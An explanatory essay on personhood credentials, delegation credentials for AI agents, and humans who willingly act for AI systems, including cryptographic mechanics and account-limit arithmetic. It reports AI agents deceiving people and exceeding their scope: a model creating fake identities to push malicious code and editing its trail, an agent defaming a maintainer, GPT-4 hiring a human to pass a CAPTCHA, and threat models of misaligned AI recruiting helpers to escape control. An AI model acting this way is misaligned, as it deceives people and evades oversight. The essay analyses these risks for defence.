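# Proving a human is present and proving whom they act for: personhood credentials, delegation to AI agents, and willing human helpers

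## Two questions about an online action: is a person there, and whom does it serve?

Digital credentials are signed electronic statements that let people prove things about themselves online. A driving licence stored on a phone is one example. In response to advances in artificial intelligence, researchers have proposed two more kinds. A personhood credential shows that its holder is a real person who has received only one such credential from its issuer, without revealing who the holder is. A delegation credential records that a person has authorised an AI agent (an AI system that takes actions such as browsing, buying or writing code) to act for them within stated limits.

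Both proposals respond to a change in who, or what, uses the internet. For decades websites limited automated accounts with CAPTCHAs (puzzles such as distorted letters, which people could read and programs could not), phone numbers, and photographs of identity documents. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, report that AI systems can solve the puzzles and can fake a selfie of someone holding a licence, while phone numbers are too easy to collect in bulk. People have also begun to use software to act for them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists customers' agents that open accounts, make claims, negotiate terms and wait on hold. A company that receives a request now has to find out whether a person is behind it and whose wishes it carries out. Credentials go a good way towards answering the first question, but the second is much harder.

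### One order, five versions

Take a firm that sells made-to-order DNA. Firms like this already have reason to look closely at their customers. US screening guidance, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes it, recommends that they compare orders with databases of known pathogens and also verify that the buyer is a legitimate member of the scientific community. A woman places an order. She is a working scientist, the firm has verified her, and the sequence matches nothing on the lists. The order could have come about in any of these ways:

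- **For herself.** She wants the DNA for a project of her own.
- **For her employer.** The head of her laboratory asked her to buy it and will pay her back.
- **Through her own agent.** She told her AI agent what she needed, and the agent filled in the order from her account.
- **For pay, on an AI's instructions.** An AI system pursuing a goal that no person gave it offered her money to order the DNA and pass it on. She knows an AI is behind the offer, and she takes the job.
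- **From conviction.** An AI system asked her for the same thing and she agreed without payment, because she has come to believe that its aims are right.

The firm may receive exactly the same messages every time, with the same login, credential, card and delivery address. It might see a difference if she ordered through the laboratory's purchasing account or if her agent identified itself as an agent, but in those cases somebody has chosen to disclose the difference. If an AI is paying her and she would prefer not to mention it, she types what she would have typed anyway, and the firm can't tell from that order alone why she placed it.

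The principal is the party on whose behalf and under whose direction someone acts. In the first three versions, the principal is a human or a human organisation. In the paid version, it is an AI. The conviction version is less clear, because the woman could fairly say that the purpose is now hers too. In both the paid and conviction versions, she is a willing helper, meaning a real human who knowingly and without coercion acts for an AI.

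### How a verifier checks a credential

A credential involves three parties. The issuer, perhaps a government office or a company, checks something about a person and grants the credential. The holder keeps it, usually on a phone, and shows it when a service asks. The verifier is that service, here the DNA firm. An attestation is a signed statement that something is true, made so that a third party can check who signed it. A credential is an attestation that can be reused.

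The check uses digital signatures. An issuer generates two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it publishes. It uses the private key and the text of the credential to compute a third number, the signature. Anyone with the public key can check whether the signature matches the text. Nobody without the private key can feasibly produce a matching signature, and changing a single character of the text breaks the match. Web browsers run this test whenever they connect securely to a site. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal proposal for registering AI agents, would have a bank check an agent's signature the same way, using a public registry of keys. This would take milliseconds, whereas confirming who may act for an ordinary company can take days. A valid signature shows that someone in control of the private key signed this exact text, but not whether the text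 is true or why they signed it.

Showing a whole credential to every website would let the websites link their records of its holder. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by convincing a verifier that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. In the usual illustration, a colour-blind friend holds a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and doubts that they differ. The friend hides the balls, swaps them or leaves them as they were, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. Someone who sees the colours is always right, while someone guessing is right half the time and has a (1/2)^20 chance, a little under one in a million, of being right twenty times in a row. The friend ends up sure that the balls differ but still doesn't know which is red. Cryptographers do the equivalent with algebra, so the holder can prove she has a valid personhood credential without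 revealing anything that would single it out.

Signatures alone do not prevent a Sybil attack, in which one actor poses as many separate participants, because anyone can generate a thousand key pairs in a moment. Adler and colleagues cite a figure of nearly 18 million bot-produced comments in the US communications regulator's 2017 public consultation on net neutrality. The main purpose of a personhood credential is to prevent such attacks, so the issuer has to make sure that nobody gets a second one.

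### Five claims that "verified" can cover

The word "verified" runs several claims together. A credential for the DNA order might support any of the five below.

| Claim | What the firm would learn | Does the answer change across the five versions? |
|---|---|---|
| A person exists | Some human being stands behind the account | No |
| The person is distinct | She is not also behind other accounts that appear to be other people | No |
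| Legal identity | Which person she is in the state's records | No |
| Authorisation | She approved this order, directly or through an agent | No |
| Purpose | Whose ends the order serves | Yes |

The personhood literature seeks to establish both existence and distinctness, which together can be called humanness. Proof of legal identity usually establishes both, since a passport belongs to one living person. A personhood credential is designed to establish them without revealing the holder's name, which protects an activist under a hostile government. A website can still suspend an anonymous holder, but someone harmed by an AI agent may want to sue the person behind it. Adler and colleagues concede that a lawsuit needs an identifiable defendant, which a personhood credential alone does not supply. Humanness is therefore different from accountability, which means that others can make a particular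 person answer for an action.

Authorisation does not follow from identity either. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that a company dealing with a customer's agent may not know whether the customer authorised it, how far that authority extends, or whether today's agent is the one the customer set up. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes "Know Your Agent" checks for payments, modelled on banks' customer checks, and distinguishes capability from authority, since an agent may be able to spend money that nobody has permitted it to spend. In *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, Denton (2025) describes how a *Washington Post* journalist found that an OpenAI agent had spent $31 on a dozen eggs, including delivery and tip, without first asking for confirmation. The customer and the account were real, but the customer had not approved that purchase.

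Banking rules already treat purpose as a separate question. Recommendation 10 of the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, requires banks to verify a client's identity, identify the beneficial owner (whoever ultimately owns or controls the money) and understand the purpose of the relationship, as *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025) summarises it. A passport helps verify identity, but to learn the purpose, a bank largely has to ask the client and then watch whether the transactions fit the answer. The DNA firm could also ask about purpose and even require a signed reply, but a woman working for an AI could lie in her reply and still sign it with a valid signature.

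### Failing to count people, failing to attribute actions

In her 2026 essay *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online*, Renée DiResta, a Georgetown University researcher who also worked on the personhood credentials paper, describes two ways an internet built for humans breaks down once agents are common. In what she calls "Sybil collapse", one human can field a thousand convincing agents, so every system that counts people stops working, including public consultations, product reviews, petitions and online votes. In "attribution collapse", an agent does something and nobody can work out how it relates to any human, which blurs responsibility. The agent may be impersonating someone, serving as a tool that someone has authorised, or acting in a person's place and using its own judgement instead of theirs.

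DiResta's example of the second is an agent called MJ Rathbun, which submitted code to matplotlib, a free charting library. After Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, rejected the code, the agent published a blog post attacking him personally. Whoever was running the agent stayed hidden and never had to take responsibility.

Proof of distinctness makes it possible to count people accurately again, without anyone having to give a name. It would have done little for Shambaugh, who faced one agent with one grievance. Shambaugh lacked the operator's legal identity and a record of what the operator had authorised. Those two claims address much of attribution collapse, because proof of identity exposes impersonators and proof of authorisation identifies legitimate delegates. They help less when an agent acts instead of a person. Someone can sign a broad permission and then leave all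 the thinking to the software, and the permission is still valid.

Neither work pays much attention to purpose. DiResta wants people to be able to prove uniqueness, identity, attributes (such as being over 18) and delegation separately, but does not list purpose. Adler and colleagues do include agents "misrepresenting whose goals they serve" among the deceptions that personhood credentials would reduce. The credential provides evidence that a real person stands behind the agent, and the threat of suspension if that person lets it misbehave gives them a reason to monitor it. Others must still infer whose goals the agent serves.

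In all three forms of attribution collapse, an agent acts and a person is, or ought to be, behind it. The roles are reversed in the paid and conviction versions of the DNA order, where a person acts for the AI. DiResta observes that agents have started to hand tasks to people and that no protocol exists even for declaring such an arrangement.

### Why an AI would need people

Researchers who study AI risk care about this reversal because of misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. Such an AI could use human help because software cannot sign a lease in its own name or move physical objects. In the Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that many AI systems are working together against humanity, and considers how they could keep people from switching off their servers. One way is to recruit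 human allies through deception, threats, or sincere promises of good treatment later. The AIs would tell these allies how to make money, and the allies would rent servers and buy property. Because the property would officially belong to a human, the authorities could find the danger very hard to detect. Karnofsky calls the scenario speculative, but the ownership step is familiar, since criminals have long put assets in other people's names.

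In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation group METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about when AI systems and robots could keep themselves running and growing without human labour. Cotra thinks it more likely than not within ten years, while Lee's median estimate is fifty. Both can imagine an earlier stage in which an AI directs people through cameras and earpieces. Cotra suggests that a thousand unskilled workers might be enough for this, but Lee thinks it would take tens of millions and hopes that people would refuse. On either forecast, an AI with bad aims would need human cooperation for some years, and anything that makes that cooperation harder to get has some value during that time.

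AI agents can already pay for people's cooperation through RentAHuman, a marketplace where they can post jobs. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, quotes a listing for someone to meet an agent's user, David, outside a club in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold Pepsi. Krook is concerned about less innocent jobs. Hiring people gives an agent hands, senses and the ability to drive, all without robots, and the people it hires may not know what the job is for.

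Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 jobs publicly visible on the site on 20 February 2026 and found that 99 had been posted through software channels rather than the ordinary web page. This does not show how many employers were AIs, because a human can post through software and an AI steering a browser would look like a human. The site's own labels do not settle the question either, since they marked 300 of the 303 posters as human, including all 99. Workers there cannot reliably tell who is employing them, so many who did work for an AI would not know it and would not be willing helpers in the strict sense.

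The case for using identity checks as a barrier is most explicit for payments. Denton, writing on the Bank of England's staff blog, argues that an AI with access to payments could hire people, buy computing power to copy itself, or advertise to sway opinion. Denton recalls that in 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 hired a person through the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to get past a CAPTCHA, a test meant to let humans through and block bots. A fairly small number of banks and card networks handle payments, and the law already requires them to know their customers. So Denton suggests registering the wallets that agents control, capping what agents can spend, and cutting them off in an emergency. Even imperfect enforcement would make it harder for an AI to use payments in these ways.

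Existing rules need work before they could do this. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce by AI agents, observes that they assume account holders are human. They also leave open who the "customer" is when an agent transacts by itself. ACAMS Today, a magazine for specialists in financial crime, warns that an agent told to design an appealing shoe might decide to sell the shoe as a test, and pose as a human to open the bank account it needs.

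Stronger checks would make it harder for an AI to open an account in its own name or an invented person's. They would do much less about the woman in the example. Denton's scheme deliberately leaves people in control of their own finances and restricts only the accounts that agents run. If she opens an account herself, under her real name, and spends from it at an AI's request, the bank will have identified its customer correctly.

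## What a personhood credential proves

In an August 2024 paper, Adler and 31 colleagues set out two requirements that any system of personhood credentials must meet. They sketch ways to meet these requirements but don't recommend a particular system.

The issuer must try to limit each person to one credential and take steps against theft and transfer. The holder must also be able to use a separate pseudonym at every service, and neither the issuer nor the services may be able to link her pseudonyms, even if they pool their records. The one-credential limit conflicts with this privacy, because the issuer has to remember people to refuse them a second credential. The design avoids this conflict by separating enrolment from use. The issuer sees the person at enrolment but learns nothing about what she will do with the credential, and each service sees what she does there without learning who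 she is.

### Enrolment

The issuer needs evidence that an applicant is a real person who has not enrolled before. This evidence can come from identity documents, biometrics or other people. A state could give a credential to everyone with a tax number, and second credentials would then be about as rare as second tax numbers. An issuer that uses biometrics compares a measurement of, for example, the applicant's iris or palm with those of everyone already enrolled. In a "web of trust", existing members vouch for new ones. Vouching is good evidence that a person exists but weaker evidence that she has not enrolled before, since someone with two separate circles of friends might collect two credentials.

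Enrollment must include an offline step at some point to keep AI systems from enrolling. The applicant need not meet the issuer. A passport can be enough, because its holder must at some point have gone through in-person steps to get it. But a lot depends on how the issuer checks the document. Electronic passports carry a chip with signed data that a phone can read and check. A photograph of a US driving licence offers nothing comparable, and AI can fake one, so an issuer that accepts photographs has in effect removed the offline requirement.

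Once the issuer is satisfied, the applicant's phone generates a key pair, keeps the private key, and sends the public key to the issuer, which adds it to a list of valid keys. Each person may add only one key. The issuer also records that the passport number has been used, so that it can refuse a second application, but it does not have to record which key went with the passport. However, if it recorded the time of each application and the time each key joined the list, anyone with both records could match keys to passports.

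### A proof and a pseudonym

Suppose the holder joins a discussion forum that wants to stop one person from posing as forty people. Her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof that she has a private key matching one of the public keys on the issuer's list, without showing which one. With this proof alone, she could sign up a thousand times, and the forum couldn't tell that all the proofs came from the same key. So her phone also computes a pseudonym from her private key and the forum's name, a kind of number cryptographers call a nullifier. A similar technique in electronic cash catches anyone who spends the same digital coin twice.

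Here is how it can work, using small numbers. Suppose a public rule turns the forum's name into 2 and the DNA firm's name into 3, and the holder's private key is 7. Her phone raises the service's number to the power of her key, divides the result by 23 and keeps the remainder. For the forum, 2^7 is 128, which leaves a remainder of 13. For the DNA firm, 3^7 is 2,187, which leaves 2. A holder whose key is 9 gets different results at both.

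| Private key | Pseudonym at the forum | Pseudonym at the DNA firm |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 13 | 2 |
| 9 | 6 | 18 |

The same inputs always give the same result, so the holder of key 7 always gets the number 13 at the forum, however many phones and email addresses she uses. If the forum bans 13, she can't come back with that credential. If the forum and the firm compare records, the forum has 13 and 6 and the firm has 2 and 18, but the numbers themselves don't show which belong to the same person. With numbers this small, anyone could find out by trying a couple of dozen keys, but real systems use numbers far too long for that. The issuer can't match them either, since it has only the public keys.

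The zero-knowledge proof must also show that the phone computed the pseudonym, 13, from a key on the list rather than making it up. A service that wants to allow three accounts per person could have the phone include a slot number (1, 2 or 3) in the computation, giving each holder three pseudonyms there that the service can't link. None of this prevents ordinary tracking, so her browser or email address may still identify her.

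### What the forum knows at that moment

The credential proves to the forum only that someone or something with access to a private key on the issuer's current list has asked for an account, and that this key has not used up its allowance there.

By Adler and colleagues' definition, the credential certifies only what the issuer *believes* about its holder. The forum therefore depends on the issuer's judgement, which may be months old, and on the issuer's honesty. Adler and colleagues point out that an issuer may know of flaws in its own system and could exploit them to hand out fraudulent credentials. Those credentials would pass every check described above.

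The forum also depends on the key still being with the person who enrolled, but the proof contains no information about that. A phone computes 13 whether the holder is using it herself, has lent it to her brother or has let an AI agent run on it. Her reasons don't affect the calculation either, so the woman in the DNA example sends the firm the same 2 whoever she is ordering for.

### Forty helpers, 120 accounts

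What the credential can do is limit numbers. Suppose an AI has people who are willing to open accounts for it. At any one service, the most accounts it can get is

helpers × issuers the service accepts × accounts allowed per credential.

Adler and colleagues prefer several issuers to one, with each issuer giving one credential per person. If there were only one issuer, people who distrusted it would have to use it anyway or go without a credential. They accept that, with several, someone could get credentials from three issuers and open three accounts.

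| Helpers | Issuers | Accounts per credential | Most accounts at that service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 40 | 3 | 1 | 120 |
| 40 | 3 | 3 | 360 |
| 6,000,000 | 3 | 1 | 18,000,000 |

The same ceiling applies if the AI steals or buys credentials, counting the people the credentials came from as helpers. The ceiling can be lower in practice. If two of the three issuers each serve only residents of a different state, no helper can hold more than two credentials, and forty helpers yield at most 80 accounts. But the ceiling applies to each service separately, so the same forty people could supply 120 accounts at the forum and another 120 at a review site.

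Without such a limit, an AI needs no helpers. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, found an example in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which seven models had to attack simulated networks. The models had access to the real internet to download tools. In the most serious sequence, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code.

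Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. The conditions were unusual because AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task by legitimate means. The agents went beyond the scope of the test in 10 of the 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5, and reported no clear indication of similar behaviour outside testing. The case shows that a current model can invent supporters for itself when accounts are easy to get, but it gives little indication of how often this happens.

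If the code-hosting site GitHub had required a personhood credential for every account, an agent working alone would have been in the top row of the table. It could not have opened even one account, let alone switched to a new identity when the first attracted suspicion. With one willing helper, it could have had three accounts. Three apparent strangers might be enough to persuade a tired volunteer to accept a piece of code. The limit on accounts per person is a much greater obstacle to an AI trying to look like a crowd. To produce the 18 million bot comments in the net neutrality consultation at one comment per account, it would need six million helpers.

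### After the account is open

If a service checks the credential only at sign-up, the check doesn't show who uses the account later, and accounts are easy to transfer. In the AISI incident, one agent left public instructions for reusing the accounts it had set up, and later agents found the accounts and used them.

Adler and colleagues acknowledge that a person can verify an account and then hand it to an AI agent. Their example is a man who verifies a dating profile with his one credential, then has an agent use it to run a romance scam. They reply that he has only one profile, where he might otherwise have had hundreds, and that the site can keep him out once it catches him. But they concede that even if a site forbade verified members to let an agent do their talking, it would struggle to notice a member doing so after signing up. They suggest looking for signs of automation, such as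 an account that is active at all hours. This is a poor long-term defence, because an agent can be made to log off at night, and they expect elsewhere in the paper that agents will become good at imitating how people behave on websites.

They also expect "authentication farms" if a credential can open any number of accounts at a service. People in these farms would verify one account after another and pass each to an AI. Bots already send CAPTCHAs to human workers, who solve them for a fraction of a cent each. If a credential can open only one account at a service, a person with one credential who sells that account can't open another there. This seems likely to deter her from selling an account at a service she uses, but less likely to deter her at one she has never heard of, where she wouldn't miss the account.

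### Renewal

To deal with lost, stolen and sold credentials, issuers make holders come back. An issuer can re-authenticate holders by checking from time to time that the person who has the credential is the one who enrolled, or it can let every credential expire after a short period so that holders have to enrol again. Re-authentication is hard to do unless the issuer keeps information that ties a person to a key, so Adler and colleagues think short expiry may be easier for some issuers.

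Either method works against a thief, who has the key but not the holder's face or passport. Neither affects an account that is already open unless the service asks for a new proof. A forum that checks only at sign-up will keep treating an account as verified after the credential behind it has lapsed.

Expiry also complicates the limit, because a holder who gets a new private key at renewal also gets new pseudonyms. Suppose the holder of key 7 renews and receives key 9. Her pseudonym on the forum changes from 13 to 6, so she appears to be a new user and the ban on 13 no longer applies to her. The forum could close every account whose holder doesn't show a current credential. This would limit forty helpers to 120 live accounts at a time, but they could still replace banned accounts at each renewal. An issuer could prevent this by making people keep the same key, but it would then have to keep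 a record of who had which key. Adler and colleagues describe a version of this problem, warning that an issuer that replaces credentials too readily will find it harder to enforce one per person.

A helper who is content with the arrangement will renew the credential. *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood* (2024) documents this in a working network that made its members prove periodically that they were distinct humans. Hidden pools of accounts soon formed. Some were cooperative, but "puppeteers" controlled most. At best, these puppeteers paid people to keep proving their uniqueness and to hand over their secret keys and control of their accounts. The payments were as low as $2 to $14 every few weeks. If "a few" means three, paying forty people at those rates would cost between about $1,400 and $9,700 a year.

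The comparison has limits. The puppeteers were human, and many of the people they paid knew less about the system than they did, so they can't fairly all be called willing helpers. People might also charge more to lend their credentials to an AI than to join what looked like a scheme for collecting network rewards. Still, a real and distinct human passed each of the regular checks while someone else held the keys.

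### Two things AI was not supposed to manage

Adler and colleagues argue for personhood credentials on the grounds that AI cannot pass for a person offline or break strong cryptography. They were writing in 2024, so both claims are worth checking again.

AI can certainly pass as human online. DiResta recounts how an employee of Arup, an engineering company based in London, sent about $25.5 million to criminals after a video meeting with what appeared to be the chief financial officer and several colleagues, all of them fakes. There is much less evidence about offline encounters. The most direct comes from Humanity Protocol, a company that verifies people by scanning their palms. Biometric Update's *Humanity Protocol pivots from Proof-of-Personhood but sticks with palm biometrics* reports that the company created four invented people on the dating app Tinder, with AI-generated faces and life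 stories. Software swiped and chatted unsupervised, with each profile keeping up more than a hundred conversations at once. Over two months, the four profiles attracted 296 matches, and forty people agreed to dates, all at the same time and place. When they arrived, company staff were waiting to explain.

Humanity Protocol staged this to advertise the need for its own product, and nobody was trying to get an AI through an enrolment check. Still, it shows the software's limit, since it could arrange forty dates but not attend any in person. That limit may matter less for enrolment than it seems to, because an AI with money doesn't have to pass for a human in person if it can pay someone to go to the issuer. Marketplaces such as RentAHuman already let agents post errands like this.

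The security of personhood credentials rests on mathematical problems, such as factoring very large numbers, that nobody knew how to solve efficiently when the paper appeared. No one has proved that an efficient method cannot exist. If a person or an AI discovered one, it could break a particular scheme, and issuers using that scheme would have to move their holders to another.

Attackers often find it easier to steal a private key than to break the cryptography. In June 2026 thieves stole private keys from Humanity Protocol and used them to create 300 million new units of the company's cryptocurrency, among other things. According to Biometric Update's *Humanity Protocol key storage error, malware infection lead to massive token breach*, backups of seven keys were on a developer's computer infected with malware. These keys controlled tokens, not anyone's personhood credential, but a credential's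 private key can also be stolen. Cryptography protects the key from anyone who tries to calculate it, but not from an AI that can break into a phone and copy the key or persuade the owner to hand it over.

### Issued and verified

The largest working system of this kind is World ID, formerly Worldcoin. Tools for Humanity, which Sam Altman co-founded, developed it. Altman also runs OpenAI, where several of the personhood paper's authors worked. The paper states that it endorses no particular system. According to DiResta, a device called an orb scans the applicant's iris, and the system turns the scan into a code, confirms that it has not verified that code before, and issues a World ID.

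World ID had 6 million sign-ups in July 2024, and Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reports about 17.9 million in April 2026, roughly 1.1 million of them in North America. These are the company's own counts, and they appear to refer to people the orb has scanned, since Biometric Update reported over 17 million verified humans in February 2026.

According to the same February report, World's app had nearly 40 million users, so fewer than half had been to an orb. Even people with a World ID had not always been scanned. Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven't scanned their eyeballs* reports that in April 2025 World's official account claimed 26.1 million World IDs, while the company counted only 12.35 million "unique humans", the holders who had been scanned. Holders can also link a passport or national identity card that has a readable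 chip. Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption* notes that this needs no visit to an orb and gives lower assurance that one person is not posing as several. A service that accepts World ID has to decide whether to require an orb scan, accept a linked document, or accept an ID with neither.

At Humanity Protocol the gap was wider. In June 2025 its website advertised more than six million "Human IDs". Its founder, Terence Kwok, said in a leaked conversation that people and programs had created nine million, many of them bots. He then confirmed to the cryptocurrency news site DL News that just under one million, about one in nine, belonged to verified humans. According to DL News' *Humanity Protocol token plummets*, anyone could create a Human ID by linking a cryptocurrency wallet and social media accounts, and only had to scan a palm to claim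 rewards. The company had promised to give away 1.2 billion tokens, which gave people a strong incentive to create IDs in bulk. DL News later clarified in a correction that the remaining eight million were not necessarily all bots, since some presumably belonged to real people who had not yet scanned a palm.

The distinction matters to a service that wants to limit accounts. If it accepts only palm-scanned IDs, an AI needs another person's hands for each one. If it accepts any Human ID, the AI can create as many as it likes, and the limit of 120 accounts for forty helpers no longer applies. In February 2026 the company said it had issued more than eight million Human IDs. Given what Kwok had said, that number should not be read as a count of people.

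Both companies now want to vouch for more than personhood. Humanity Protocol has announced a move to credentials for facts such as age, residency and eligibility for work. World is taking its checks into dating, where a romance scammer who hands his verified profile to an agent would be a practical problem, and Tinder is extending a Japanese trial to the United States. World is also working with the software companies Okta and Vercel on ways to confirm that a human approved certain actions by an AI system. In October 2026 it launched tools for banks. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) reports that these tools combine liveness checks and credentials with verification of AI agents. But to confirm an approval, a bank needs a record of what the person approved, which a personhood credential doesn't contain.

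## What a delegation credential proves

MJ Rathbun, the AI agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer Scott Shambaugh in February 2026, had a human operator. The operator came forward anonymously in the middle of that month, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*.

Matplotlib's volunteers were receiving so much poor code from people using AI that they required every contribution to involve a human who could show that they understood it, as Shambaugh explains in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). This rule should have kept the agent out. Shambaugh closed the agent's request as a matter of routine, and the agent then published an attack on him.

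In a later post on The Shamblog, Shambaugh relays the operator's account. The operator described the agent as a social experiment and ran it with OpenClaw, software that lets people run autonomous AI agents from their own computers. The agent had its own accounts, and the operator switched it between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it was doing. Its main job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software. The operator also told it to keep a blog, and when it reported that someone had commented on its work, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before it was published, but left the agent running for six days afterwards.

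Nobody outside can check this account. Shambaugh puts the chance that the agent acted by itself at 75%, that the operator directed or approved the attack at 20%, and that a person was only pretending to be an agent at 5%. Activity records on The Shamblog place the attack eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of work that continued day and night. This is good evidence that software was at work but weaker evidence that it acted alone, since the operator could have messaged it at any point. Shambaugh found some clues to the operator's location and chose not to publish them.

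A delegation credential could have supplied part of what was missing: the operator's name and a reliable record of the agent's instructions.

### Three tokens

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes adapting widely used login technology so that a service can verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person has given it the permissions it needs.

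Their design builds on two existing standards. OAuth 2.0 lets someone give one service limited access to her account at another. For example, a calendar service can read a customer's itinerary from an airline, even while she is offline. OpenID Connect adds a signed statement about who has logged in. The company that runs the login and signs the statement, such as Google, is called an OpenID Provider. South and colleagues use the existing statement about the user and add two more for the agent. All three are "tokens", small signed files that software can check.

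| Token | What it contains | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| User ID token | Information about the person | The OpenID Provider, which signs it |
| Agent-ID token | An identifier for the agent and, optionally, its abilities and limitations | The provider with which the person registered the agent |
| Delegation token | The permission, its limits and how long it lasts | The person, who signs it |

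The agent-ID token can list an agent's limitations as well as name it. South and colleagues imagine a doctor whose diagnostic agent logs in to a patient portal with the doctor's ordinary credentials. The agent can read only text, so it skips a specialist's video assessment and bases its diagnosis on the rest. If the agent's token had listed this limitation, the portal could have requested that a human review the video.

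How much the user ID token reveals depends on the account it is linked to. South and colleagues would allow a link to an email account, a workplace account, or a stronger digital identity. If Rathbun's operator had linked the agent to a throwaway email address, Shambaugh could have verified the address without learning who the operator was.

### One order, from permission to receipt

Take the version of the DNA order in which the scientist uses her own agent. Suppose she wants a particular fragment, will pay up to $300 and needs it ordered by Friday evening. Under the three-token design, the purchase could go like this:

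1. On Monday she logs in to her OpenID Provider, which signs a user ID token.
2. She registers her agent with the provider, so that the firm can later ask the provider about it. The company that supplies the agent could do this in the background.
3. She signs a delegation token that lets the agent place one order with this firm for up to $300. It expires at 18:00 on Friday. It also gives one web address where the firm can check whether she has revoked the permission and another for recording what the agent does.
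4. The agent finds the fragment for $240 and presents the tokens to the firm.
5. The firm checks the signatures, the expiry time and the revocation address, and compares the order with the limits.
6. The firm accepts the order and adds it to the record.

The delegation token also contains a hash of each of the other two. A hash is a short number that software computes from a text, and changing the text changes the hash. If someone attached a copy of her delegation token to a different agent's ID, the hashes would not match and the firm would refuse the order.

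If she stops trusting the agent on Wednesday, she can revoke the permission without waiting for Friday. Revoking it protects her only if the firm checks the revocation address before it accepts an order. South and colleagues warn that when an agent saves time by presenting its tokens directly and skipping the full login procedure, the service has less assurance that the tokens are still current.

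Under the full procedure, she may have to sign in again for every service her agent uses, much as people do when they set up a new email program. Her OpenID Provider can also see which services the agent uses and could build a detailed profile of her from that. South and colleagues suggest that agents could instead carry credentials that services check without contacting a central provider. That would be better for privacy, but developers would have to rebuild functions such as revocation, which OpenID Connect already handles well.

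### Limits that software can enforce

The $300 limit is easy to check because it is a number. People mostly give agents instructions in ordinary language, which are much harder to turn into limits. South and colleagues distinguish limits on tasks ("draft a financial report") from limits on resources, such as which files an agent may open or which websites it may use. They recommend relying mainly on resource limits, because ordinary software can enforce them without interpreting anything.

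In one of their examples, a user writes that the agent may read and change the "projectAlpha" folders but must stay out of the financial ones. A language model turns this into a formal list of permitted and forbidden folders, which the user reviews before it takes effect. This review can fail because mistakes are harder to spot in a longer list, and because people who get too many approval requests start granting them without reading them.

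Once a resource limit is in place, however, it holds even if someone tricks the agent or the agent turns out to have bad aims. An agent without access to the financial folders can't leak them. This is probably the best security argument for delegation credentials.

A delegation credential would not have helped Shambaugh much. With a well-verified user ID token, he could have found out whom the agent belonged to, but the agent could still have published its attack without exceeding its permissions. It submitted its code, posted its comments and published its blog through the same GitHub command-line tool, and its operator wanted it to do all three. Permission to publish on the blog would have covered the attack, and even a narrower permission to blog about its coding work might have, since the post was about a rejected piece of code.

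A delegation token would not have satisfied matplotlib's rule either. The volunteers wanted a person who understood the code, and the token would have shown only that a person had let an agent submit it.

### Passing permission down a chain

Agents increasingly give work to other agents. The scientist's agent might ask a purchasing agent to deal with the firm, and the purchasing agent might use a third agent to pay. The basic rule for such chains is that each step may narrow the permissions but never widen them. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) calls this scope attenuation. If P₀ is the set of actions the scientist permits, and P₁ and P₂ are the sets that her agent and then the purchasing agent pass on, the rule is P₂ ⊆ P₁ ⊆ P₀, meaning that every action in a later set must also be in the one before it.

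| Who gives the permission | Who receives it | Firms | Most per order | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The scientist | Her agent | Three DNA firms | $300 | Friday 18:00 |
| Her agent | A purchasing agent | One of the three | $300 | Thursday 18:00 |
| The purchasing agent | A payment agent | The same one | $240 | Wednesday 18:00 |

The firm needs to see all three grants because the last one could have a valid signature and still exceed what the scientist allowed. If the purchasing agent had signed a grant for $400, the firm should refuse it.

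Making each grant no wider than the one it came from does not limit total spending. Suppose the scientist means to spend $300 altogether, and her agent gives two purchasing agents $300 each. Neither grant is wider than hers, but together the two agents can spend $600. A single budget can also be overspent if two requests are checked at the same moment and the balance is enough for either one but not both. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, describe a protocol from their company, ChainIT, that deals with this by setting the money aside before it authorises a payment, so that the same money is not available to the second request.

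Agents may also misunderstand each other. In an example from South and colleagues, a project-management agent, Alice, asks an accounting agent, Bob, for financial data and passes on the user's limits in plain English. Bob replies with a precise version of those limits, such as read-only access to two columns of one dataset. Either the user or Alice then approves it. If Alice does, one AI has checked another AI's reading of the user's instructions, and the user may never see the result.

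Otsuka and colleagues reviewed about 80 sources on agent identity and found that OAuth 2.0 deals well with one step of delegation but not with several. They regard the lack of a deployed standard for verifying longer chains as the central gap in accountability. They also found no agreed way to translate OAuth permissions into what an agent can do.

Ordinary practice is further behind. Otsuka and colleagues cite a figure of 21.9% for organisations that treat agents as having their own identities. Another 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are in effect passwords for software. If ten agents share a key, the key alone can't show which agent placed an order or who authorised that agent.

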